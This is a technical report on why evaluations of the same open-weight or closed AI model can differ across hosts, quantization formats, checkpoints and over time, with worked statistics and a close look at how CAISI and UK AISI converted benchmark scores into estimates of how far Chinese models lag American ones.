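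## Which copy of an open-weight model was tested?

Anyone can run a copy of an open-weight model, and two copies of the same model can perform differently. In July 2026, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 the same month without using Z.ai's service, but did not name the host it used or say how that host stored the model's parameters. Part of any difference between the two institutes' results could therefore come from differences between the copies they tested.

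### How one model becomes many services

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied companies that host open-weight models for paying customers. Of the 29 hosts in the sample in late 2025, 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Advertised prices were often close to the developer's own, but speed, context limits and error handling varied much more. The study did not measure the quality of the answers. Li and colleagues work for a company that routes customers' requests to different hosts, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of host matters.

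Each host needs serving software, which loads the weights and does the calculations. Two programs, or one program on two kinds of chip, can round intermediate results slightly differently. If two possible next tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, which changes the rest of the answer. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to hosted and local copies of two small models, with every copy set to pick the most likely token each time. The hosted and local answers never matched exactly, so different wording is poor evidence that a host has swapped the model.

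The chat template matters much more. A language model reads a conversation as one string of tokens, and the template adds the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested two downloadable copies of a DeepSeek coding model that came without a template, so the software used a generic one. The copies solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks with the generic template, and 98 and 101 with the correct one.

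Hosts can also set a lower context limit, which is the amount of text the model can read at once. Kimi K2 Thinking accepts up to 256,000 tokens. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step would reach that limit after 128 steps, but would reach a 64,000-token limit after 32. The software then has to cut or summarise the earlier text, or end the attempt. A slow host can also cause failures if the test has a time limit. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some hosts generated text up to 18 times as fast as others running the same model on the same task.

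Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how a model picks each token. At temperature $T$, the software raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, they have about 99% and 1% at temperature 0.5. Moonshot recommends a temperature of 1 for Kimi K2 Thinking, so a tester who lowered it to make results more repeatable might also make them worse.

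Reasoning models write out their thinking before each action, so testers must also choose whether the software shows the model that thinking again at the next step or deletes it to save space. If the thinking is deleted, the model can still see the commands it tried but not why it tried them, so it may repeat a failed idea. CAISI followed the developers' recommendations on this setting for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, as it did for context length, temperature and system prompt.

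### What quantization does to the numbers

Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Developers commonly release weights in a 16-bit format. The FP8 format uses 8 bits per parameter and INT4 uses 4, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 2 terabytes at 16 bits and half a terabyte at 4.

A simple method divides every weight in a group by a common scale, rounds to a whole number, and multiplies by the scale again when the model runs. With 4 bits, the whole numbers might run from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is −1.40, the scale is 1.40 / 7 = 0.2, and each weight becomes a multiple of 0.2. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, so the steps are much smaller:

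| Original weight | After 8-bit rounding | After 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.2 |
| −0.47 | −0.474 | −0.4 |
| 0.83 | 0.827 | 0.8 |
| −1.40 | −1.400 | −1.4 |

If the network multiplies each of these weights by 1 and adds the results, the exact total is −0.92. The total is −0.93 with the 8-bit copy and −0.80 with the 4-bit copy. One unusually large weight can make the rounding error much worse. If the last weight were −14 instead of −1.40, the 4-bit scale would be 2, and the other three weights would round to zero. Quantization software limits this problem by using a separate scale for each small group of weights. FP8 also spaces its values unevenly, with finer steps near zero.

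Moonshot used quantization-aware training in the later stages of training Kimi K2 Thinking, according to NVIDIA's *kimi-k2-thinking* (2025), the page for a copy of the model that NVIDIA hosts. This method rounds the weights during training, so the training can correct for the errors that rounding causes. When someone compresses a model only after training, the rest of the network has not been trained to compensate for those errors.

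Moonshot reported all its benchmark scores for K2 Thinking at INT4, so a tester who runs it at INT4 is using it as the developer intended. Converting it to 16 bits would make it take up about four times the memory without adding detail, because 0.2 stored with more digits is still 0.2. By contrast, an INT4 copy that a volunteer made from a 16-bit model has lost some of the original's detail. Readers can't tell from a "4-bit" label alone which kind of copy was tested.

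### What CAISI and UK AISI ran

CAISI tested the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit one because a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, suggested that Z.ai served FP8 to its users. FP8 is a sensible choice for comparing GLM-5.2 with other products as customers receive them. The 16-bit version would be a better choice for testing what a well-equipped attacker could do, since the attacker could run it and it might be slightly more capable. CAISI did not state the number format it used for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

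Published comparisons suggest that FP8 usually lowers scores only slightly. Cai and colleagues tested five older models at their original precision and at FP8. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, no model lost more than half a point. On a set of mathematics problems, the score of the smaller of two Llama models fell from 20% to 15%, but the larger model's score did not fall. GLM-5.2 is far newer than any of these models, so the results are only a rough guide to how FP8 would affect it.

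UK AISI has published less about its copies. It did not use the developers' services for the open-weight models, but it may have rented another company's service or run the weights itself. It did not report reproducing any of the developers' scores, so readers can't rule out a faulty copy as the reason for a weak result.

A faulty copy could explain V4 Pro's results. The model matched Opus 4.5 on UK AISI's short hacking tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on "The Last Ones". A fault that appears only in long transcripts would have this effect, but so would a real weakness in carrying out long plans. GLM-5.2's copy probably had no severe fault, at least early in a run, because the model reached step 7 of "The Last Ones" with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model.

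### How much damage could CAISI's check miss?

CAISI checked its copy of GLM-5.2, including the effect of quantization, by matching Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. For V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced only DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score. CAISI did not publish the developers' scores alongside its own or say how close the scores had to be to count as a match.

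This check would catch a severe fault, such as a missing chat template. It is much weaker against a moderate one. If a model answers 90% of 198 questions correctly, the standard error of one run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{198}} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on this test is close to the developer's, at 91.4% with a standard error of 2.0 points. The developer's score has a similar standard error, so the difference between the two has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2} \times 2.1 \approx 3$ points. A difference usually needs to be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from chance, so a loss of less than about 6 points could go undetected.

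A drop from 90% to 84% would matter because it cuts the odds of a correct answer from 9:1 to about 5:1. If a fault reduced the odds by the same proportion on every benchmark, the model would lose just under 100 points on the scale CAISI used for V4 Pro. That is more than the gap between V4 Pro, which scored 800, and GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749.

The 6-point figure may be too pessimistic, because it is calculated as if the two runs used different questions. Suppose a model always answers 86% of the questions correctly, always misses 6%, and gets the other 8% right half the time. It still averages 90%, but the difference between two runs now has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a 3-point loss would be detectable. CAISI could also have narrowed the margin by repeating the test several times, but it did not say whether it did.

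AIME 2026 adds less precision, since it has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points in a single run. But it requires long answers, and Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that long outputs expose quantization damage and memory faults that short benchmarks miss. Moonshot uses an earlier AIME in its own checks of hosted copies. CAISI's check on GLM-5.2 was therefore better than its check on V4 Pro, although CAISI ran both models with maximum thinking, which makes answers longer even on GPQA.

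Neither test requires a model to use tools over many steps. If a task takes 100 steps and any failed step ruins the attempt, a model that fails each step with probability $f$ succeeds with probability $(1-f)^{100}$. That is 61% when $f$ is 0.5% and 37% when $f$ is 1%. A fault that raised the failure rate from 0.5% to 1% could therefore lower the success rate on a long task by 24 percentage points, yet be almost impossible to detect with a set of separate questions.

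Real agents can often recover from a failed step, for example by reading an error message and trying again, so the loss would usually be smaller. CAISI could measure the loss directly by running the FP8 and 16-bit copies of GLM-5.2 on PortBench with the same agent and budget. That would isolate the effect of quantization, though any fault in CAISI's software would affect both copies.

### Can a tester check somebody else's copy?

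A tester who rents a hosted copy can't inspect its weights but can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Cai and colleagues tried several such comparisons in April 2025. First they trained classifiers to distinguish the writing of four models from that of FP8 and INT8 versions of the same models. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although earlier researchers had reached about 98% when they used the same method to tell unrelated models apart. Asking a model about its size or number format worked less than 5% of the time.

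Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a statistical method called model equality testing in 2024. The tester collects many answers from the hosted copy and the trusted one, then checks whether answers from different copies differ more than answers from the same copy. Cai and colleagues used it to look for INT8 versions of Llama models, with answers of up to 50 tokens. With smaller models, it detected the INT8 version in fewer than 20% of trials. It worked better with larger models, but when the host used the INT8 version for only a fifth of its answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the test's false alarm rate.

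*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, June 2025) introduced a more sensitive method. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the tester gets one answer from the hosted copy and 100 from a local copy. The tester then uses the local copy to score how expected the words in each answer are, and notes where the hosted answer ranks among the local ones. If the copies are the same, the hosted answers should be spread evenly over all the ranks, so if too many rank as unusual, the copies probably differ.

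Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a quantized model from 0 to 100%, and averaged the detection rate over that range:

| Quantized version | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 64% | 59% | 39% |
| 8-bit | 13% | 5% | 5% |

The test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time, and it could not detect 8-bit versions of Mistral or Gemma. It detected a mismatch in more than 95% of trials at two commercial hosts of the Llama model, Nebius and Novita. A mismatch shows that the hosted copy behaves differently, but not why or whether it is worse. The tester also needs a local copy to compare against. Because Zhu and colleagues limited answers to 30 tokens, the test would miss a fault that appears only in long outputs.

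These tests can also react to trivial differences. Model equality testing flagged Hugging Face's copy of Mistral in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

Cai and colleagues say token probabilities are stronger evidence of a model's identity than text is, but many hosts don't provide them, and they differ slightly across hardware even when the model is the same. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model is running, though the host has to agree to use it. In their test, it reduced total output by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once.

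Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose another method that needs the host's cooperation. An auditor puts a hidden statistical pattern into a model's summaries of its reasoning and later checks for it. They designed the method to detect a switch to another model family or size. Their definition of a switch excludes moving the same model from 16 bits to INT4, though they run separate checks for such changes.

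### Checking tool use and downloaded files

Moonshot's checks are closer to what an agent does. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* says the company created them because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and customers had no easy way to find out. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the tester sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* page lists two main measures: how closely the host's copy matches the official service in when it calls a tool, and how often its calls have the correct format.

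Moonshot scores the first measure with F1, which penalises both missed and extra calls and equals 1 for a perfect match. Suppose the official service calls a tool on 1,286 prompts, and a host's copy calls one on 1,100 of those and on 100 others. The copy's F1 is $2 \times 1{,}100 / (1{,}286 + 1{,}200) \approx 0.88$. Some mismatch is normal because the model's output is partly random. On one set of 4,000 prompts, Moonshot's standard service made 1,286 successful calls and its faster service made 1,301.

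Neither service made a formatting error in those calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce this with Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used serving program, and calls the first results "broken". A government that downloads the right weights could have the same problem, and a science quiz would not reveal it.

A well-formed tool call can still be the wrong choice, so a copy could pass the format check and do poorly on real tasks. The later version of the verifier, Kimi Vendor Verifier, adds a full programming test with an agent, but Moonshot has not released that part. Moonshot also uses its own service as the standard, so the tool-call check can't find a fault in that service. Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, which gives it a commercial interest in the results.

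Patodiya checked 305 quantized and full-precision model files for faults. People download these files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. Each file got 15 short programming tasks, and files that looked broken got the full set of 164. Seven files solved six tasks or fewer. All seven were small models, with 4 billion parameters or fewer, compressed to roughly 2 or 3 bits.

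Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got exactly the same parameters. The recipe had therefore broken the models, rather than file corruption, and a check that the files matched their recipe would have missed the problem. Adding a calibration step, which uses sample text to decide which weights need the most careful rounding, raised the score of one Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 0 to between 76 and 113 tasks at three levels of compression. The uncalibrated recipe had worked on a Qwen model half the size, so a recipe that works on one model may fail on another.

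The 15-task screen detects near-total failure but can miss a large loss of capability. One model file solved 13 of the 15 tasks but only 10 of 49 others, while a less compressed version of the same model solved 28 of the 49. Governments mostly test much larger models with milder compression, so the 2.3% failure rate in Ollama's library does not estimate how often the copies governments test fail.

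### How much do hosts differ?

He and colleagues measured the differences between hosts by sending the same tasks to several hosts of each model, with results published in September 2026. On small sets of multi-step mathematics problems, some models scored the same everywhere and others did not:

| Model | Hosts | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 | 100% and 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4 | 100% and 100% |
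| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 80% and 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 56% and 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 53% and 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 40% and 75% |

The larger gaps partly reflect chance. If 11 identical hosts each answered 20 problems with a 60% chance of success on each, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 35 percentage points, as the Llama 3.3 hosts' scores did. The equal scores at the top of the table are weak evidence that the hosts are equally good, because the problems were too easy to reveal differences between them.

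He and colleagues therefore ran larger tests, with 100 to 150 questions per host. Many hosts of the same model were about equally accurate, but there were exceptions. One copy of Llama 3.3 70B performed almost normally on knowledge questions but far worse on multi-step reasoning. Reproducing a developer's score on a knowledge test would not have revealed this problem.

More expensive hosts tended to be faster but not more accurate. Across 21 combinations of model and test, the median rank correlation between a host's price and its accuracy was 0.05. Two hosts that advertised the same number format could also differ sharply in accuracy. GLM-5.2 had 27 hosts in one of these tests, so a government that rents a copy has many to choose from and could pick an inaccurate one.

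These tests covered mathematics, knowledge and short programs, so they don't show how much hosts differ on tasks that take an agent hundreds of steps, where small faults have more chances to affect the result. A government could measure this by running one model on "The Last Ones" through three or four hosts as well as on its own servers.

### Whose price?

The choice of copy also affects claims about cost. In its V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI counted the tokens the model used on CAISI's own servers and multiplied them by DeepSeek's list prices. It compared the resulting cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it judged close enough in ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

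Those figures apply to someone who buys from DeepSeek. He and colleagues found that the most expensive host of a model charged between 1.5 and 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. Even on the benchmark where V4 Pro had its largest advantage, it would be more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini if the host charged a little more than twice DeepSeek's price. Some hosts may charge less than the developer. Li and colleagues estimated that choosing among hosts could cut the cost of one Qwen model by 38% compared with buying from its developer.

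Discounts for cached text can matter more than the basic price. DeepSeek charged 1/120 as much for cached input as for new input, while OpenAI charged one-tenth as much for GPT-5.4 mini. In one attempt at a task, an agent might write 200,000 tokens, read 300,000 tokens of new text, and reread enough cached text to bring its total input to 20 million tokens. At list prices, that attempt would cost $1.50 with V4 Pro and $2.60 with GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro would cost $35.50 on a host that matched DeepSeek's other prices but gave no discount for cached text.

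UK AISI also applied the developers' advertised prices to copies that ran elsewhere, and warned that real costs may vary. It compared models on tasks that both solved every time:

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

GLM-5.2 would lose its advantage on a host that charged 2.5 times Z.ai's price. V4 Pro would keep its advantage unless the price rose about 45-fold, far more than the differences He and colleagues found between hosts. But V4 Pro could still lose its advantage on a host that doesn't discount cached text, because agents reread so much.

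Both institutes also left out tasks that either model failed, but an attacker pays for failed attempts too. If each attempt costs $1 and half fail, each success costs $2 on average. A cheap model that fails often may therefore save less money than these comparisons suggest.

Someone who runs the weights on rented computers pays by the hour rather than by the token. If a server costs $40 an hour and an attack takes five hours, one attack costs $200. If the server can run ten attacks at once in those five hours, each costs $20. Neither institute has published what it paid to run the open-weight models.

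## What happens to a result when the model behind the name changes?

The company that hosts a model can change it at any time without changing its name. A published score may then describe a version that customers can no longer use, and people outside the company may not know.

### What can change, and who can see it

Some services let customers request a snapshot, a fixed, dated version of a model. Others offer only a general name, which may point to a newer version a month later. Even when the snapshot stays the same, the provider can change the system around it.

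| Change | What an outside tester can see | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| New version under the same name | Often nothing, unless the provider announces it | Request a dated snapshot |
| Different filter | More or fewer blocked requests | Repeat a few sensitive tasks at the start and end |
| Different system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) | Sometimes a change in tone or content | Compare answers over time |
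| New tools, such as web search | Usually an announcement or new tool calls | List the tools and switch off the rest |
| Different default reasoning effort | Longer or shorter answers and waits | Set the effort explicitly |
| Retirement | Requests fail | Finish reruns before the model goes |

A system prompt can change in ways the developer did not intend. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A safeguard test during one of these incidents would have measured a product that xAI had not meant to offer.

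None of these changes affects weights that a tester has already downloaded. The tester also controls the system prompt, tools and reasoning effort. A host, however, can change a rented copy without telling customers. Testers can also accidentally change their own results by updating the software that runs the model.

### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its development. Anthropic gave UK AISI two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and both went by that name. The earlier one completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The newer one did so in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

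The completion rate doubled, but ten attempts is a small sample. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and from about 26% to 88% for the newer one. By Fisher's exact test, two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change from 30% to 60%.

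AISI also used a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial systems. The earlier checkpoint never completed it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Assuming the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, two equally capable checkpoints would show a combined difference this large across the two networks about 7% of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but the evidence is not conclusive.

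Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and distinguishes an "early" internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger "April" version, which Anthropic gave to selected companies. The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The April version was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version and concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special, which was right about that version.

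Epoch AI attributes the "Cooling Tower" completions to the April version. Its estimates are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 3 to 13 months for that version and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5, and they depend partly on AISI's results. Still, a reader who sees only the name "Mythos Preview" beside a score cannot tell which of two quite different models produced it. McFadyen and colleagues avoid this problem by stating that they used the newer checkpoint and that AISI's first report used the earlier one.

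### One family name, two DeepSeek models

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and an updated version, R1-0528, in May. CAISI tested both, and the table includes DeepSeek's later V3.1 for comparison.

| Benchmark | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 16.7% | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 26.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 25.4% | 44.6% | 54.8% |
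| GPQA (science) | 72.6% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3% | 73.3% | 77.6% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0% | 87.6% | 86.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 82.7% | 81.9% | 82.2% |

The R1-0528 update more than doubled the Cybench score and added 19 points on SWE-Bench Verified, but hardly affected the two knowledge tests. After the update, a claim about the hacking or programming ability of "DeepSeek R1" would have been out of date, even though a claim about its knowledge would still have held. On Cybench, R1-0528 also scored much closer to V3.1, a model with a different name, than to the original R1. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so the size of the increase there is uncertain, but scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks.

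Anyone can still download both versions of R1 and repeat the comparison. If the developer of a closed model made a similar update and withdrew the older version, outsiders could test only the newer one.

A test can also change while keeping its name. CAISI added questions to its censorship test between its DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking reports and warned that scores from the two reports are not directly comparable.

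### How testers detect a change

The simplest way to check whether a model has changed is to give it the same questions at different times and compare the scores. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this in 2023 with versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the approach needs thousands of queries, and that the study compared versions that were openly different, so it did not test whether a supposedly fixed model had changed. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

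Testers can also compare the distribution of a model's answers without grading them. Researchers use the model equality test to compare two hosts, but it can also compare one service with itself a month later.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper method for services that reveal log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process several customers' requests together. The tester therefore repeats the request and averages the values. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in two periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens seen, the difference between the periods is

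$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|.$$

To judge whether $S$ is unusually large, the tester pools the answers from both periods, splits them at random many times and calculates $S$ for each split. If hardly any random split gives a value as large as the one from the actual periods, the model has probably changed.

The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small models, through fine-tuning, added noise and deleted weights. They then measured how well three methods could tell altered models from originals. The accuracy figure below is the chance that an altered model shows a larger difference than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

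| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality test | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The margins of error for the algebra questions and the log probabilities overlap, so the price difference is clearer than the difference in accuracy.

The team also checked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a 3% chance of changing during a two-week test and a 58% chance of changing within a year. Drift is therefore a small risk during most government tests, but it becomes a large one for anyone who relies on the result a year later.

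The team found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints, but it observed them for a combined total of only 6.9 years, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The team also set a high threshold for detecting a change, which would miss small shifts. No provider confirmed a change. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

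Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. For the others, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose a small change to the model raises one token's log probability by $d$ relative to the other. At temperature $T$, the model then picks that token with probability

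$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}.$$

If $d$ is 0.01, the probability at temperature 1 rises from 50% to only 50.25%, and a tester would need more than 100,000 answers to notice. At temperature 0.002, it rises to 99.3%, which a handful of answers would reveal. To find suitable prompts, the tester sends many random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get different answers. For most of the services tested, this search took fewer than 1,500 requests. Checks after this search cost about a thirtieth as much as checks with earlier text-only methods.

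In government tests, both methods could miss a change to the model's filter, because one that blocks requests for attack code would probably let the letter "x" through. They also don't show whether a change matters, because they can detect fine-tuning too slight to affect a hacking score. A tester who finds a change therefore still has to rerun some of the real tasks.

Some faults also affect only part of a service's traffic. The 2026 paper cites bugs in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. If each request independently had a 16% chance of a fault, 97% of agent attempts with 20 requests would include at least one fault.

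### How results age

A result can become outdated even if the model stays the same, as newer models and better agent software appear. An institute can't rerun a model that the developer has retired, so it has to keep the old score and settings.

UK AISI's chart of progress on "The Last Ones" mixes settings in this way. AISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each with up to 100 million tokens. It ran the older Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o with only 10 million, and it gives no reason. If Sonnet 3.7 could have gone further with more tokens, the chart overstates the progress made since that model. When Epoch AI used these results, it left out runs below 100 million tokens, except those of GPT-4o, which had clearly stopped improving long before 10 million.

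The alternative is to keep the test the same for years. AISI still limits its short hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models used only 70 of the 96 tasks for the same reason. But a fixed test eventually becomes too easy. Only six tasks in the suite take human experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the newest models can handle.

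Institutes can retest open-weight models for as long as they keep the files. Over the years, they could therefore have up-to-date scores for old open models but outdated scores for the closed models used as comparisons.

### The Frontier Lag audit

Academic papers often describe models that newer ones have overtaken. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often in *Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026 and revised in September. They searched a database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education or science. They used a language model to extract the details from each paper, and compared the best model in each with the best one publicly available at the time of the test on Epoch AI's general capability index.

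The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of the test, so most dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The estimated dates may account for part of the larger figure, or researchers who report dates may also choose newer models.

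The audit also found that, among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts reported whether it was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, although the researchers had tested particular models.

These figures do not apply directly to governments. The audit excluded reports outside journals and preprint servers, so it would have left out the web pages where CAISI and UK AISI publish most of their results. The institutes also usually test a new model within weeks of its release and name it in the headline.

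Their comparison models can still be out of date. In December 2025, CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking with Opus 4 from May and GPT-5 from August, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in November. CAISI's finding that Kimi K2 Thinking was behind on hacking and programming still holds, since a newer American model would probably have widened the gap. The outdated comparison would have been a problem if CAISI had found the Chinese model level with the American ones.

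### What a tester needs to record

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for published tests. Their list of important settings includes the snapshot, test date, reasoning mode, tools, agent software, prompts and sampling settings. Governments also need to record filters, token budgets and how they ran any downloaded model. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is one of the more detailed government reports, but it would not be enough to repeat the test exactly:

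| What to record | What CAISI published |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Model names, without snapshot dates |
| Test dates | April 2026 |
| Reasoning effort | The level for each model |
| Filters | Nothing |
| Prompts and sampling settings | "Developer-recommended" for V4 Pro, without the values |
| Agent software | The ReAct agent in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, without a version number |
| Token budgets | The limits for three benchmarks |
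| Hardware and number format | Two types of chip, but no number format |

The phrase "developer-recommended" identifies the settings only while the recommendations stay the same. If DeepSeek edits them, a later tester could follow CAISI's description and still use different settings. Publishing the values would prevent this.

For a downloaded model, the tester should also keep the files and publish a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. For a closed model, the tester should keep the full transcripts. Nobody can rerun the test once the developer retires the model, but another tester could use the transcripts to regrade the answers or check whether a filter ended an attempt.

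## How do these limits distort comparisons between American and Chinese models?

CAISI's best-known comparison puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the leading American models. A limit that lowers every model's score equally hardly changes this estimate, but one that lowers only V4 Pro's scores makes the lag look longer. The size of that effect depends on how CAISI converts task results into months.

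### From task results to months

The calculation starts from a table of which models solved which tasks. For the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI used results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and it lists V4 Pro's results on nine. It then fitted the simplest form of item response theory, the one-parameter model. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

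$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the models' successes and failures. Because the software also estimates the difficulties, CAISI can compare models that took partly different tests, provided that enough other models took both.

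The statistical model has one parameter per task, so it treats tasks as differing only in difficulty. It also treats ability as a single quantity, which poorly describes an AI model that is excellent at mathematics and weak at hacking. CAISI chose the statistical model because it is simple and predicts results well.

CAISI then stretches the abilities onto a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. One unit of $\theta$ is worth $400/\ln 10 \approx 174$ points. The third column below shows what the scores imply for a task that V4 Pro solves half the time:

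| Model | Score | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 43% |

The 51-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is within the margin of error, but the 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is far outside it and means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task.

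The last step is to draw a line through each country's leading models. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI explains that a model counts as leading if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country, and that the lines start with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If the American line is $A(t) = a + bt$, the lag of a model with score $R$ released at time $t_R$ is

$$L = t_R - \frac{R - a}{b}.$$

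The lag is the time between the American line passing V4 Pro's score and V4 Pro's release. The result agrees with CAISI's simpler match of V4 Pro with GPT-5.

Choosing record-holders introduces a small bias, because a model is more likely to set a record if chance raised its score. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by the researchers who run the WeirdML benchmark, notes that this bias favours whichever side has more models in the data. CAISI does not say how many of its 35 models are American and how many are Chinese.

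### How much could a testing flaw change the lag?

GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4 Pro, so American models gained about 460 points in the 8 months after they reached V4 Pro's level, or about 57 points a month. Dividing the points a model loses in testing by this rate converts them into months of American progress.

If a weak prompt cuts a model's score from 55% to 50%, its odds fall from 1.22 to 1, a loss of $400 \log_{10} 1.22 \approx 35$ points, or 0.6 months. If the prompt cuts the score from 95% to 90%, the odds fall from 19 to 9, a loss of about 130 points, or 2.3 months, although the score drops by the same 5 percentage points.

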